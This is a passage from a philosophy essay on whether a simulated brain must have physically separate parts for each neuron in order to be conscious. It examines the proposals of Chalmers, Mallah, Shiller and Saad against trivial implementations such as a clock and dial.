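A defender of the requirement can avoid most of these problems by choosing individual neurons as the parts. P and Q are then separate cells, whatever they represent. Each persists for years and has a membrane that combines the signals it receives. A brain then satisfies even the mechanism version of the requirement, while a serial computer still violates it.

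But the defender then has to explain why overlap among neurons matters when overlap among the things they represent doesn't. In the layout that stores three virtual neurons as one number, seven memory cells together determine the states of all three. The memory cells are separate, just as P and Q are. If the overlap between colour and shape in a brain is acceptable because the neurons are separate, the overlap between virtual neurons in a computer might be acceptable because the memory cells are separate.

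The natural answer is that consciousness depends on the organization among neurons, so the parts have to be separate only at that level. This would break the parallel, but it would also make the requirement depend on an unsettled scientific question. Someone who believes that a coarser organization is enough, as global workspace theory suggests, can't give this answer, because their theory is about perceptual systems and memories, which may well share neurons.

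Neurons might also turn out to be the wrong parts of the brain to choose. According to Campero and colleagues, some researchers think that conscious experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field. The fields of different neurons spread through the same space and add together, so the parts of such a mind would not occupy distinct regions. The theory might be false, but overlap alone would be an odd reason to reject it.

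### Which computers the objections exclude

An objection to consciousness in one kind of computer may not apply to another. Campero and colleagues classify fourteen objections to digital consciousness by how much each would rule out. First-degree objections challenge the idea that consciousness depends only on computation, but leave digital consciousness possible. Second-degree objections imply that the right structure would be difficult to achieve in a digital system, and third-degree objections imply that it would be impossible. The classification is neutral, and its authors disagree about how good the objections are.

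Campero and colleagues place integrated information theory in the third degree. That is fair for conventional computers, but the theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. If engineers built such a brain from digital circuits, as they can build the three-neuron ring from flip-flops, it would be digital in the ordinary sense. Campero and colleagues focus mainly on standard architectures and treat brain-like hardware as a separate question.

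Campero and colleagues note that Searle's Chinese Room could be read as an objection to a particular kind of program or to any attempt to get a mind from computation. On the second reading, no program would be enough to produce a mind on any hardware, though a machine that duplicated the brain's causal powers might still be conscious.

Shiller co-wrote the classification, yet it has no entry for his integrity constraints. The closest entry covers architectural demands, such as that computations really happen in parallel. Campero and colleagues put these in the first degree because they threaten digital consciousness only if they are especially hard to satisfy. Shiller takes a similar view of his constraints, which he ties to specific technical choices rather than to artificial minds in general.

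Some of those choices are much easier to change than others. An ordinary serial computer can satisfy continuity if it reserves memory for each virtual neuron. Causal integration and the mechanism version would both require a different machine, with separate updating circuits for every neuron. Such a machine is possible in principle but would be enormously difficult to build for a whole human brain, so the objection might belong in the second degree. The state version excludes much less, because a programmer can run the same simulation on the same computer with separate memory cells.

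## Defining distinct parts without spatial separation

Chalmers required the parts of a computation to occupy separate regions because that was the easiest way to ensure that they were independent of one another. A functionalist who thinks simulated brains are conscious could look for a condition on parts that doesn't depend on regions. The new condition would have to allow an ordinary serial simulation, even if the operating system moves the memory pages that hold the neurons' data, and still exclude the mappings that let a clock and a dial implement almost anything.

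### Independent variability

Chalmers says the real constraint on his automata is that their parts be "independently variable". The simplest proposal is therefore to keep this requirement and drop the requirement that the parts occupy separate regions. Every combination of part states must still be possible, and each must lead to the right successor state.

Separate memory cells pass easily. The layout that stores the states of three neurons as one number, N, also passes easily, because each of the eight combinations has its own code and each code leads to the correct next one. We can even change one neuron alone, for example by changing N from 0 to 70 to turn *a* on in state 000.

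A functionalist might welcome this result because the simulation is faithful, but unfortunately a clock and a dial also meet the non-overlap requirement. The dial needs only two positions, one for each of the three-neuron network's cycles, which have six states and two states.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 | Clock at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | 000 | 100 | 110 | 111 | 011 | 001 |
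| Dial at 2 | 010 | 101 | 010 | 101 | 010 | 101 |

After that the pattern repeats. All eight combinations appear, and each leads to its proper successor. A dial with eight positions, one for each starting state, would also meet the further demand that any neuron can be changed alone at any moment. No two states of this network have the same successor, so the eight positions always stand for eight different combinations. Some turn of the dial will therefore change *a* and leave *b* and *c* as they are.

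The single-number layout's success is therefore a reason to be wary of the independent variability condition. But the layout may not be as empty as the clock and dial, because the two differ in a way the condition doesn't capture. To simulate a different network, an engineer would have to change the computer's table of successors, whereas with the clock and dial she would only have to redraw the chart.

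In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes Christopher Moore's even more compact case. A single particle bouncing between mirrors can run a universal Turing machine, with the tape stored in the binary digits of the particle's position. The tape squares can vary independently, although only the particle moves. As in the single-number layout, the physical set-up determines which state comes next.

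Shiller discusses a different condition, independence, which requires that the material underlying one part not depend on the states of the others. He illustrates it with the Brain Pointer, a wall of frozen brains, one for every possible brain state, with an arrow that moves from brain to brain. Which tissue counts as a given neuron depends on where the arrow points, and so on the state of the whole brain. Independence fails both tests. The neurons on the chart always depend on the same clock and dial, so it allows them. It also excludes merged pages, because which frame holds *b* depends on which other neurons are in the same state as *b*.

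### What one part reveals about another

Mallah thinks false implementations arise when the mapping does work that the system should do. To prevent this, he proposes two rules of *basic independence*, one about the past and one about the present.

Under the past rule, the physical state behind a part must not reveal more about the earlier values that produced it than the part's own value does. Suppose neuron C fires if and only if A and B both fired at the previous step. If C is off, there are three possibilities for A and B. Suppose C is instead implemented by a scale that holds a 1-gram weight if A fired and a 2-gram weight if B fired, and C counts as on when the scale reads 3 grams. A reading of 1 gram reveals that A fired and B did not, which can't be inferred from C being off, so the rule excludes the scale. A real circuit for "A and B" could satisfy the rule by producing the same low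 voltage in all three cases.

Under the present rule, the physical state behind one part must not reveal the value another part has at that time. Mallah adds this rule because the past rule misses cases in which a mapping splits one variable into many. For example, a device that checks only whether a number from 0 to 255 is less than 54 would seem to test for primes if we mapped its lowest 54 inputs to the binary digits of the 54 primes below 256. Its output is a single digit that reveals nothing extra about the past, but its input is one number, which reveals all eight of the supposed digits at once.

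The present rule excludes the clock and dial, since anyone who knows the two readings behind one neuron's value can look up the values of all the others. The past rule makes no difference in the three-neuron network, because each neuron's value comes from just one other neuron, whose earlier value can already be worked out from it.

Mallah doesn't discuss operating systems, so the following verdicts on the memory layouts are a reconstruction.

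| System | Independent variability | Mallah's two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory cells | passes | passes |
| Reused memory | passes | passes if only the copy in use counts |
| Merged pages | passes | passes |
| One number, with a table | passes | fails |
| One number, decoded at each step | passes | passes at certain moments |
| Clock and dial | passes | fails |

When memory is reused, *a*'s page-table entry and the digit it points to reveal only *a*'s value. If we counted every place where *a* might be, we would also be looking at other neurons' digits.

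With merged pages, *b* and *c* share the "off" frame in state 100, which violates the state version of the non-overlap requirement. But from *b*'s entry and the contents of that frame, one can infer only that *b* is off, not that *c*'s entry leads to the same frame. As Mallah notes, his present rule can allow one physical variable to partly determine several parts.

If the machine stores the neurons as one number, N, and looks up the successor in a table, the layout fails because every neuron's state can be worked out from N alone. The version that decodes N into three registers does better, because Mallah's definition lets some physical states stand for no state of the computation. We could therefore choose to read off the network's state only when all three registers are full, and N would then only carry the values from one step to the next. The state version of the requirement still excludes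 this machine because it applies at all times.

The two rules do better than independent variability on both tests, but they exclude too much if applied strictly. A signal from A probably leaves different chemical traces on neuron C than a signal from B does, even if C doesn't fire in either case. If those traces count as part of C's state, the past rule implies that C doesn't compute "A and B", and a brain might fail the test.

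Mallah deals with a similar problem, a pointer whose exact position carries slight traces of other variables. He sorts the positions into ranges that don't overlap, lets each range stand for one value, and tests for independence using only the ranges. This also allows the two-weight scale again, with readings of 0 to 2 as "off" and 3 as "on". That seems right, because a scale that sets off an alarm at 3 grams detects whether both weights are there. The prime-testing scale with eight weights still fails. Neither 16 nor 18 is prime, so a reading of 17 is a range of its own and reveals whether each weight is there.

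### Rows, columns and addresses

The present rule has another consequence that Mallah wants to avoid. Imagine a panel of lights in rows and columns, with exactly one light on. Let I be the lit light's row number and J its column number. Both depend on the same set of lights, so the rule implies that they aren't independent. Mallah thinks they are, because rows and columns are real features of the panel.

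He therefore introduces *inheritance*. A part inherits a label if its value depends on how the physical values are distributed across that label. If we swap two columns of the panel, the lit light stays in the same row, so I inherits the row label but not the column label. When we test whether I reveals J, we ignore information about labels that I doesn't inherit. I and J then count as independent, even though a single light determines both.

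Quantum mechanics gives Mallah a serious reason for this change. It describes two particles with a single wavefunction, which assigns a value to every combination of their positions. Each particle's position depends on the whole wavefunction, much as I and J depend on the whole panel. All known computers are quantum systems, so without a change like this, the parts of an ordinary computer might not count as independent either.

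The labels have to come from the system itself. Nine lights in a line, numbered 0 to 8, don't become a grid just because we write 5 as "row 1, column 2". This affects the pointer with four positions, which seemed to contain two elements, A and B, that swap values. If the positions are in a line, both elements have the same label, and the device fails the non-overlap requirement. But if we move the positions to the corners of a square, A can be the row and B the column. The pointer still jumps between positions 2 and 3, but A and B now seem to count as independent.

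Inheritance implies that a device gains a second part when somebody bends its track. This is odd, and it makes inheritance less convincing as an account of what a mind needs, whatever its merits for quantum physics. Inheritance also doesn't help with the clock and dial, since every neuron on the chart depends on both readings and there is no label to ignore.

A computer's memory is often a line of addresses that a program treats as a grid, for instance to draw a picture on a screen. Mallah gives an example in which two stored numbers, X₁ and X₂, determine which other variable the machine updates. The variable's place in the line is

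3 + X₁ + C·X₂,

where C is the width of the grid. If C is 10, X₁ is 4 and X₂ is 2, the machine updates variable 27. The grid is now part of how the machine works, so Mallah suggests letting it *transfer* to the labels. He would do the same for a tangle of transistors wired so that each one responds to its neighbours on an imaginary grid.

Page tables are similar, because they map a virtual address to a digit wherever the digit is stored. If transference is legitimate, a neuron's virtual address is plausibly a real label. Mallah warns that we must check that such allowances don't let trivial systems qualify, and he has no general proof that they don't. The allowances probably don't help the clock and dial, since the clock only ticks and the dial stays at one setting.

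Chalmers suggests a related two-stage definition to handle virtual memory. First, the machine must implement a larger automaton, whose elements might be the frames, page-table entries and registers, each in its own region. Second, the brain's automaton must bear a suitable mathematical relation to the larger one. For example, *a*'s value could be the digit stored at the location given by *a*'s page-table entry. Chalmers admits that the definition would then depend heavily on which relations count as suitable. If any relation were allowed, a clock and a dial would pass the first stage because they are separate objects, and could then be mapped to any automaton at the second.

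### Real things and abstractions

A simpler objection to the clock and dial is that a part has to be a real thing, and the neurons on the chart are not. A *carving*, in Shiller's terms, is any scheme for dividing a system into parts and specifying their states. In a *concrete* carving, every part is a real thing made of some of the system's material. An *interpretive* carving only gives conditions for a system to count as having a part in a certain state, and these conditions can involve any facts about the system. Our division of an economy into companies is interpretive, because laws, paperwork and people's intentions determine which companies exist.

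Interpretive carvings work for simulated neurons, which are abstractions from the circuits below them. But they work equally well for the clock and dial, so they pass only one of the two tests. Concrete carvings depend on which things are real, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think any combination of material objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and your nose, is itself an object. Others think only one thing exists, in which case a brain has no real parts. Shiller prefers to keep interpretive carvings and add constraints, so that a theory of consciousness doesn't have to settle this dispute.

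Virtual neurons might be real things. In *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), Chalmers defends the view that virtual objects are digital objects. As Claus Beisbart explains it, a cat in virtual reality is roughly a data structure, constituted by computational processes in the hardware. Beisbart argues in *Virtual Realism* (2019) that if Chalmers is right about virtual reality, the same should hold for objects in scientific simulations. A virtual neuron would then be real enough for a concrete carving.

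This seems to sort the examples correctly. A program with separate, reused or merged memory has a data structure for each neuron, a program that looks up N in a table has a single data structure for all three neurons, and a clock and a dial have none. But we need to know which computations a machine performs to know which data structures it contains, so someone who claims to find a program in a rock will also claim to find its data structures there.

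*The Social Furniture of Virtual Worlds* (2020) argues that data structures are fundamentally social objects. If so, they are like Shiller's companies, and whether a simulated brain has neurons may depend partly on what other people intend. It would be strange for someone's consciousness to depend on that. Chalmers thinks data structures have causal powers, and a functionalist would do better to appeal to those powers directly.

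### Natural and gerrymandered states

Another approach is to restrict which physical conditions can count as a part's states. On the chart, "*a* is on" means that the dial is at 1 and the clock at 2, 3 or 4, or that the dial is at 2 and the clock at 2, 4 or 6, and so on. In a separate memory cell, it means that the cell has a certain voltage. Shiller compares gerrymandered conditions to the philosopher's colour word "grue", which applies to blue things first seen before 2000 and to green things not seen before then. A *naturalness* constraint would exclude such conditions. According to Shagrir, Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly suggests that the detailed physical states we group together should resemble one another.

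Reusing memory makes the condition longer, but the page tables keep it from being arbitrary. The single-number case is harder to judge. Neuron *a* is on when N is 1, 70, 85 or 91. The binary digits of these numbers follow no obvious pattern, but the arithmetic rule is short, since these are the codes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. On a common account of naturalness, a property is less natural the harder it is to define in terms of fundamental physics, but by that standard "this neuron is firing" isn't very natural either.

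Chalmers doesn't use this approach against Putnam's rock because he thinks having a mind should be an objective matter, and he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states. Shiller thinks the problem is that naturalness comes in degrees, with no obvious threshold, while many people think consciousness is all-or-nothing. He replies that functionalists may have to accept vague consciousness anyway. This answers the worry about degrees, but we would still need to know what makes one grouping more natural than another.

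Matthias Scheutz proposes choosing a physical theory first, such as circuit theory, and using only the groupings it supplies. Shagrir replies that a computer scientist can choose a theory to suit a machine's purpose, but a functionalist can't, because it would be circular to use one theory for people and another for rocks on the grounds that people have minds and rocks don't.

Shagrir also shows that natural groupings don't always pick out a single computation. He describes a circuit that emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. The circuit computes "and" if "1" means more than 5 volts, but "or" if "1" means more than 2.5 volts. A machine built from such circuits could run two complex programs at once in exactly the same matter. Naturalness wouldn't exclude this, because both groupings are simple ranges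 of voltage, and neither would the non-overlap requirement, because each program could still have separate parts.

### Actual causes

All these proposals assume that implementation depends partly on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Shiller challenges this assumption in "Bomb Threats for Functionalists", which Brad Saad discusses in *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*. In Shiller's example, someone stands beside a bomb so sensitive that it has a high chance of exploding in any given millisecond, but by luck it never does. Whatever state the bystander's neurons are in, they are most likely to be destroyed next, so the bomb seems to disrupt the dependencies that make up the brain's organization, yet the bystander is surely conscious.

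Mallah handles similar cases cautiously. He imagines a computer with a monitor that would override any departure from a fixed sequence of states, although no departure ever happens. He leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats what it does as a fixed series of inputs. We could treat the bomb the same way. If we hold fixed that the bomb doesn't explode, each neuron would still have responded normally to different signals. This approach is harder to apply to Shiller's other version, in which tiny bombs sit inside the synapses, because it is less clear what to leave out of the mapping. Saad thinks our intuition is also less reliable there. We know from driving and combat that outside dangers don't remove consciousness unless they change what happens in the brain, but we have no experience of anything like bombs in synapses.

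Saad suggests a more radical solution, defining the basis of consciousness by which states actually cause others instead of by unmanifested dispositions, which concern what would have happened in other circumstances. A wall and a laptop running Microsoft Word differ greatly in their actual causes and effects, so Saad sees a presumptive case that this definition would avoid the triviality problem. It would also exclude the film of firing neurons, in which no light causes another.

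Saad's proposal doesn't exclude the clock and dial by itself. When the clock moves from 1 to 2 with the dial at 1, its first reading causes the next. On the chart, the first reading makes *c* off and the next makes *a* on, so *c*'s being off seems to cause *a*'s being on. To deny this, we have to require that *c*'s being off be a separate event from *a*'s and *b*'s being off, which is again a condition on distinct parts. The proposal might replace the appeal to dispositions, but it still needs something like Mallah's rules.

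With that addition, it is fairly permissive about shared hardware. In a simulation with separate memory cells, the 0 in *c*'s cell causes the 1 in *a*'s cell through the processor, which other neurons can use at other times. When *b* and *c* share a merged page, the processor reads the same digit through *b*'s entry to update *c* and through *c*'s entry to update *a*, so the two effects have different routes. The table that turns 70 into 91 has no such routes, because the number as a whole causes the next one.

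If only actual causes count, a hardware fault that could change both neurons on a merged page but never happens is also irrelevant, like the bomb that never explodes.

This means a faithful simulation is no longer guaranteed to have what matters for consciousness, because its fidelity depends partly on states and inputs that never occur. Saad accordingly takes the bomb problem as evidence against computational functionalism, since which program a system runs also depends partly on how it would respond to inputs it never receives. A functionalist who follows him has to argue that the computer's actual chain of causes is enough like the brain's. The processor's many intermediate steps could count against that similarity, even if every neuron has its own memory cell.

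## Treating separate parts as sufficient but not necessary

A functionalist who can't find a better definition of distinct parts could keep the one that requires separate matter, but weaken the principle that uses it. Non-overlapping parts with the right organization would be enough for consciousness, but a system without them might be conscious too. A simulated brain whose neurons overlap would no longer be a counterexample, because the principle would imply nothing about whether it is conscious.

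### Two principles

The non-overlap requirement is half of a principle that works in both directions. The weaker principle keeps only the other half.

- *Two-way version:* a system is conscious if and only if non-overlapping parts of it have the right organization.
- *Sufficiency-only version:* a system is conscious if non-overlapping parts of it have the right organization.

If a simulation lacks non-overlapping parts, the two-way version implies that it isn't conscious, while the sufficiency-only version doesn't settle whether it is. Doctors reason similarly about patients who may be unconscious. A patient who follows spoken instructions is conscious, but one who doesn't may still be conscious and be deaf or paralysed.

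What the sufficiency-only version implies depends on what "non-overlapping" means. Under the mechanism version of non-overlap, it guarantees consciousness only where every neuron has its own machinery, and leaves all serial simulations undecided. This makes the mechanism version the most cautious choice here, although it is the boldest in the two-way version, where it rules out consciousness in every simulation on a serial computer. The state version guarantees consciousness to any faithful simulation of a conscious brain that gives each neuron its own memory cells, even on a serial computer. Someone who retreats to the sufficiency-only version to avoid taking a position on serial simulations therefore needs the mechanism version.

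The retreat helps with the simulated woman whose computer merges two neurons' memory pages. On the two-way version with the state version of non-overlap, she loses her experience of the apple when the pages merge. The sufficiency-only version implies that she is conscious before and after the merger, and is compatible with her being conscious while the pages are merged.

The sufficiency-only version is a reconstruction from two of Chalmers's claims. The first is his thesis of computational sufficiency, quoted by Shagrir, that "the right kind of computational structure suffices for the possession of a mind". This leaves open whether there are other ways to have a mind. The second is his remark that his conditions for implementing an automaton, which include distinct regions, are "at the very least sufficient". He leaves open how far they can be loosened. Together these claims imply that the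 right organization in separate regions is enough for a mind. An overlapping simulation could still be conscious, either because it implements the brain's automaton despite the overlap or because a mind doesn't require that automaton.

Traditional functionalists can't claim only that the right organization is enough for a mind, as Chalmers does, because they hold that pain *is* a functional state. If it is, nothing can be in pain without being in that state, just as nothing can be water without being H₂O. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* accordingly describes functionalism as a source of necessary conditions for mentality that are in one respect stronger than behaviourism's, because some possible organisms have minds according to behaviourism but not functionalism. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) likewise considers the computational theory as an answer to the question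 of which conditions are necessary and sufficient for a physical system to have a mind.

A traditional functionalist can still weaken the requirement partway, by saying that the organization is necessary but that separate parts are only one way to have it. They would then have to describe the other ways in a way that excludes the clock and dial.

### Rocks and Blockhead

The sufficiency-only version blocks Putnam's argument that functionalism implies a rock has a mind, because even a rock with a clock and a dial has no separate piece of matter for each neuron. It therefore avoids the choice that Chalmers thought Putnam's result would force on us, between accepting an extreme form of panpsychism, the view that minds are everywhere, and giving up the principle behind artificial intelligence.

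Because the principle gives only a sufficient condition, it doesn't imply that rocks are unconscious. This may not matter much, since we have no particular reason to think that they are conscious. Blockhead is a bigger problem, because mainstream functionalists deny that it has a mind, and the principle can't support that judgment.

They could add a loose necessary condition. Perhaps nothing is conscious unless some mapping, however strange, makes every transition in the right organization come out correctly, including the ones that never happen. This excludes the film of the firing neurons. It also excludes an ordinary rock, if the organization has to include the right responses to inputs. (Some people are blind, deaf and paralysed, but Chalmers points out that they still have inputs if we count signals to the optic nerve or the visual cortex.)

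Even so, Blockhead may meet the necessary condition if it is given a dial and opens a different sheet for every history of inputs, since it then has a record of its inputs. Chalmers finds the case slightly unclear because any real table is finite and has no next state at its edge, but he notes that a human life is finite too. Blockhead and an overlapping simulation would then both meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the theory would not settle whether either is conscious.

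### Merging three neurons

Most people who expect simulated brains to be conscious want a principle that implies it. They could add to the sufficiency-only version the rule that a conscious system stays conscious when we change how it stores and updates its neurons' states, as long as those states still depend on one another in the same way.

We can test this rule on the three-neuron network, which stands in for a whole brain. The series below starts with separate memory cells, which the state version of non-overlap allows, and ends with a small Number Mapper. The series is new, but Shiller's machine inspired its last stage. The middle column shows what is in memory when *a* and *b* are on and *c* is off.

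| Stage | Memory in state 110 | How the machine finds the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cells | 1, 1, 0 | applies each neuron's rule |
| Two neurons merged | 1 for *a* and *b*, 0 for *c* | recovers *a* and *b* by division, then applies the rules |
| One number, decoded | 91 | recovers all three by division, then applies the rules |
| One number, with a table | 91 | looks up 91 and finds 1 |
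| Arbitrary labels, with a table | 7 | looks up 7 and finds 0 |

We merge the first two neurons by storing them as one number, (10a + 6b) mod 15. As in the single-number layout, dividing this number by 3 leaves remainder *a*, dividing it by 5 leaves remainder *b*, and both neurons depend on its last binary digit. Neuron *c* keeps its own cell until the next stage, when all three neurons share N, the number used in the single-number layout.

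The table can replace the calculations gradually. Programmers often have a program save its results in a *cache* to avoid repeating calculations. The first time N is 91, the program divides, applies the rules and saves the answer. The next time, it looks the answer up. After one cycle of six steps, the cache covers every state in the network's usual run, and the program will never divide again unless somebody puts the network into 010 or 101.

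In the last stage, we replace the eight codes with the labels 0 to 7 in a jumbled order. The usual run becomes 4, 2, 7, 0, 5, 1 and back to 4, while 3 and 6 lead to each other. Three memory cells, as many as there are neurons, are enough to hold a label, but every neuron's state now depends on all three cells.

The extension rule allows each of these changes, so it implies that a brain stored in the last way would be conscious. It also allows us to replace the table with a clock and a dial, because with a suitable chart the neurons' states would still depend on one another correctly. The rule therefore brings back the triviality problem, and anyone who wants to extend the principle has to disallow one of the earlier changes.

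Nothing in the last machine's table makes 7 stand for 110 rather than 011. We can assign the eight combinations of neuron states to the eight labels in 8! = 40,320 ways. These assignments fall into groups of 12 that give the same rules, because we can start the loop of six at any of its six points and the loop of two at either of its two. The one table therefore implements 40,320 / 12 = 3,360 different sets of rules for three neurons. Some of these differ only in the names of the neurons or in which value counts as "on". There are 3! × 2³ = 48 such renamings, which leaves at least 3,360 / 48 = 70 distinct networks.

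If this kind of overlap were harmless, a table for a whole brain would also have the organization of an enormous number of other brains. One could accept this. Chalmers thinks one piece of matter can have more than one mind, for example when a computer runs two complex programs, and he suggests attributing minds to pairs of a system and an automaton. But a computer running two programs has to carry out the steps of each, whereas a single lookup in the table would count as a step for every one of these minds.

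The single number that the program decodes doesn't have this problem. The program divides it by 3, 5 and 7 and uses each remainder separately. If we read a different network into N, its neurons would correspond to nothing in those calculations. The most defensible place to draw the line is therefore between decoding and the table. Neurons may share matter in storage as long as the machine itself separates their values when it uses them. This is close to Mallah's view that an implementation is false when the mapping does the computation in place of the system.

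A program with a cache would cross this boundary while it ran. One could reply that the cache's entries came from calculations that did separate the neurons, but then two identical tables could differ in whether they supported a mind because they had been filled in differently.

A cache for whole-brain states would be useless in practice, because a brain would almost never return to exactly the same state. A cache for small groups of neurons is more realistic. If ten on/off neurons respond to one another and to twenty neurons outside the group, a table of 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, covers every case. A simulation built from such groups would keep the groups separate, but not the neurons inside a group when it updated them. We could enlarge the groups until one table covered the whole brain, and no particular size looks like the point at which consciousness would end. Shiller expects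 our intuitions about intermediate systems to be weaker than those about pure cases like the Number Mapper, and he thinks digital computers are intermediate systems.

### Mindless systems with separate parts

Dropping the necessary condition can only remove cases in which the principle wrongly implies that something is unconscious. If the two-way version wrongly implies that something *is* conscious, so does the sufficiency-only version.

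Shiller describes two systems that raise this worry. In the China Brain, which comes from Block, each citizen of China keeps track of one neuron and uses a radio to tell the people responsible for neighbouring neurons when it fires. In the Neural Anthology, a publisher brings out a new edition of an atlas of a single brain every year. The editors work through the previous edition page by page and deduce the next state of each neuron. Over the decades, the editions go through the states of a brain that perceives and acts. Shiller finds it plausible that neither system is conscious.

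The table shows what the sufficiency-only version implies about these and two earlier examples. The recoded Number Mapper has one binary digit for each neuron, and the copying system has regions that each store everything the others contained.

| System | With the state version | With the mechanism version |
|---|---|---|
| Recoded Number Mapper | conscious | no answer |
| Neural Anthology | conscious | no answer |
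| China Brain | conscious | conscious |
| Copying system | conscious | conscious |

The recoded Number Mapper shows that the state version is too permissive even without an extension. It stores each neuron's digit in its own place but updates all the digits with one table. A rule requiring machines to keep the neurons' values separate when using them would exclude it. A functionalist who likes that rule should add it to the original principle as well.

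Many functionalists would accept that the China Brain is conscious. We could replace a person's neurons with people and radios one at a time, and the fading qualia argument would apply as it does to silicon chips.

The copying system is harder to accept. Chalmers mentions that one could insist that such a huge system really does contain every computation, as Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible book. He prefers to rule the system out, but hasn't settled on the extra condition needed to do so. Since nature doesn't allow such a system, it is a problem for the sufficiency-only version only if the principle is supposed to follow from what consciousness is.

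Functionalists who want to count simulated brains as conscious might keep the principle and add a separate one for simulations. The new principle would need its own justification. Shiller imagines a theory on which being conscious means having a global workspace or being a toaster. It agrees with global workspace theory about ourselves, the only systems we can check, but it is worse because the combination is arbitrary. A theory with one clause for brains and another for computer simulations would look similarly arbitrary unless brains and simulations had something relevant in common. If they do, that common feature explains why both are conscious, and separate matter is just one way of having it.

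Mallah's simulation principle, which would let us ignore the software layers between a brain simulation and the hardware, could provide such a link. But the principle admits the Number Mapper if it allows any mapping at each layer, and it adds no new systems if it requires the neurons to be separate at every layer. Mallah faces the same problem with his own independence rules. He calls the basic ones "sufficient, but not necessary", and then has to check that each exception doesn't admit something trivial.

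### Separation as evidence

A still weaker view is that separate parts are evidence of consciousness but don't guarantee it. This view easily accommodates the copying system, since evidence can be misleading. It also fits Mallah's use of spatial separation as a rule of thumb.

Evidence has to work in both directions, however. Suppose an engineer is 60% confident that a machine is conscious, and thinks it equally likely that its neurons overlap and that they don't. If learning that they are separate would raise her confidence to 90%, then learning that they overlap must lower it to 30%, because her present confidence has to be the average of the two:

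0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

The same is true of someone who fully accepts the sufficiency-only version. She thinks separate parts would make consciousness certain, so with the same starting figures, learning that the parts overlap would lower her confidence to 20%. The principle doesn't settle whether the overlapping machine is conscious, but she has still learned that it lacks a feature that would have guaranteed consciousness.

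Separate parts are mainly evidence that a machine's organization is real and not invented by whoever drew up the mapping. This evidence matters less once we know how the machine works. If a rock's supposed neurons all depend on the same clock and dial, we have good reason to suspect the mapping. But when two virtual neurons share a merged memory page, we already know why they overlap and that the processor still distinguishes them, so the overlap is hardly evidence that their organization is invented.

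The size of the effect is also guesswork. Shiller notes that introspection doesn't help us choose between conditions that our own brains all meet, and we can't collect a sample of conscious machines and count how many have overlapping parts. The evidential view is easier to defend than the sufficiency-only version, but the numbers a person puts into it will mostly reflect what she already thought about simulations.

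### Deciding how to treat a simulation

People may have to decide how to treat a simulated brain before anyone settles these questions. Shiller mentions decisions about how much effort to put into making such a system's life go well, how much server space to give it and when to switch it off. Treating an unconscious system as conscious wastes resources, while treating a conscious one as unconscious may cause suffering or miss a chance to create a good life. If we compromise in proportion to our uncertainty, we will probably give the system too little or too much. These mistakes could happen on a large scale, because one person might be able to run far more digital minds than anyone could have children or pets.

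Shiller advises against building systems whose consciousness is in doubt, where possible. He treats the proposed constraints on implementation as "open theories", which we should take seriously without expecting to prove them. Engineers could then build systems that satisfy most of the constraints, and so are fairly clearly conscious, or very few, and so are fairly clearly not.

The sufficiency-only version supports only the first half of this advice. Under the state version of non-overlap, a programmer can guarantee that a faithful simulation of a conscious brain is conscious by giving each virtual neuron its own memory cells. Under the mechanism version, she would need new hardware. But the principle would not imply that the simulation was unconscious, however thoroughly she mixed the neurons together.

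This matters most for pain, since Shiller thinks that scrambling only the parts that realize a mind's unpleasant states might spare it from suffering. Suppose a laboratory simulates a patient's brain to test painkillers, and stores the neurons involved in pain as one scrambled number. If separate parts are necessary for experience, the laboratory has some basis for thinking the simulated patient feels no pain. But if they are only sufficient, she may still be suffering, because the scrambling has only removed a guarantee that she does.

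Shiller also mentions removing the capacity for well-being and suffering from any system whose consciousness is in doubt. An engineer could do that with a newly designed artificial mind, but the laboratory can't do it and still have a faithful simulation of a patient in pain.
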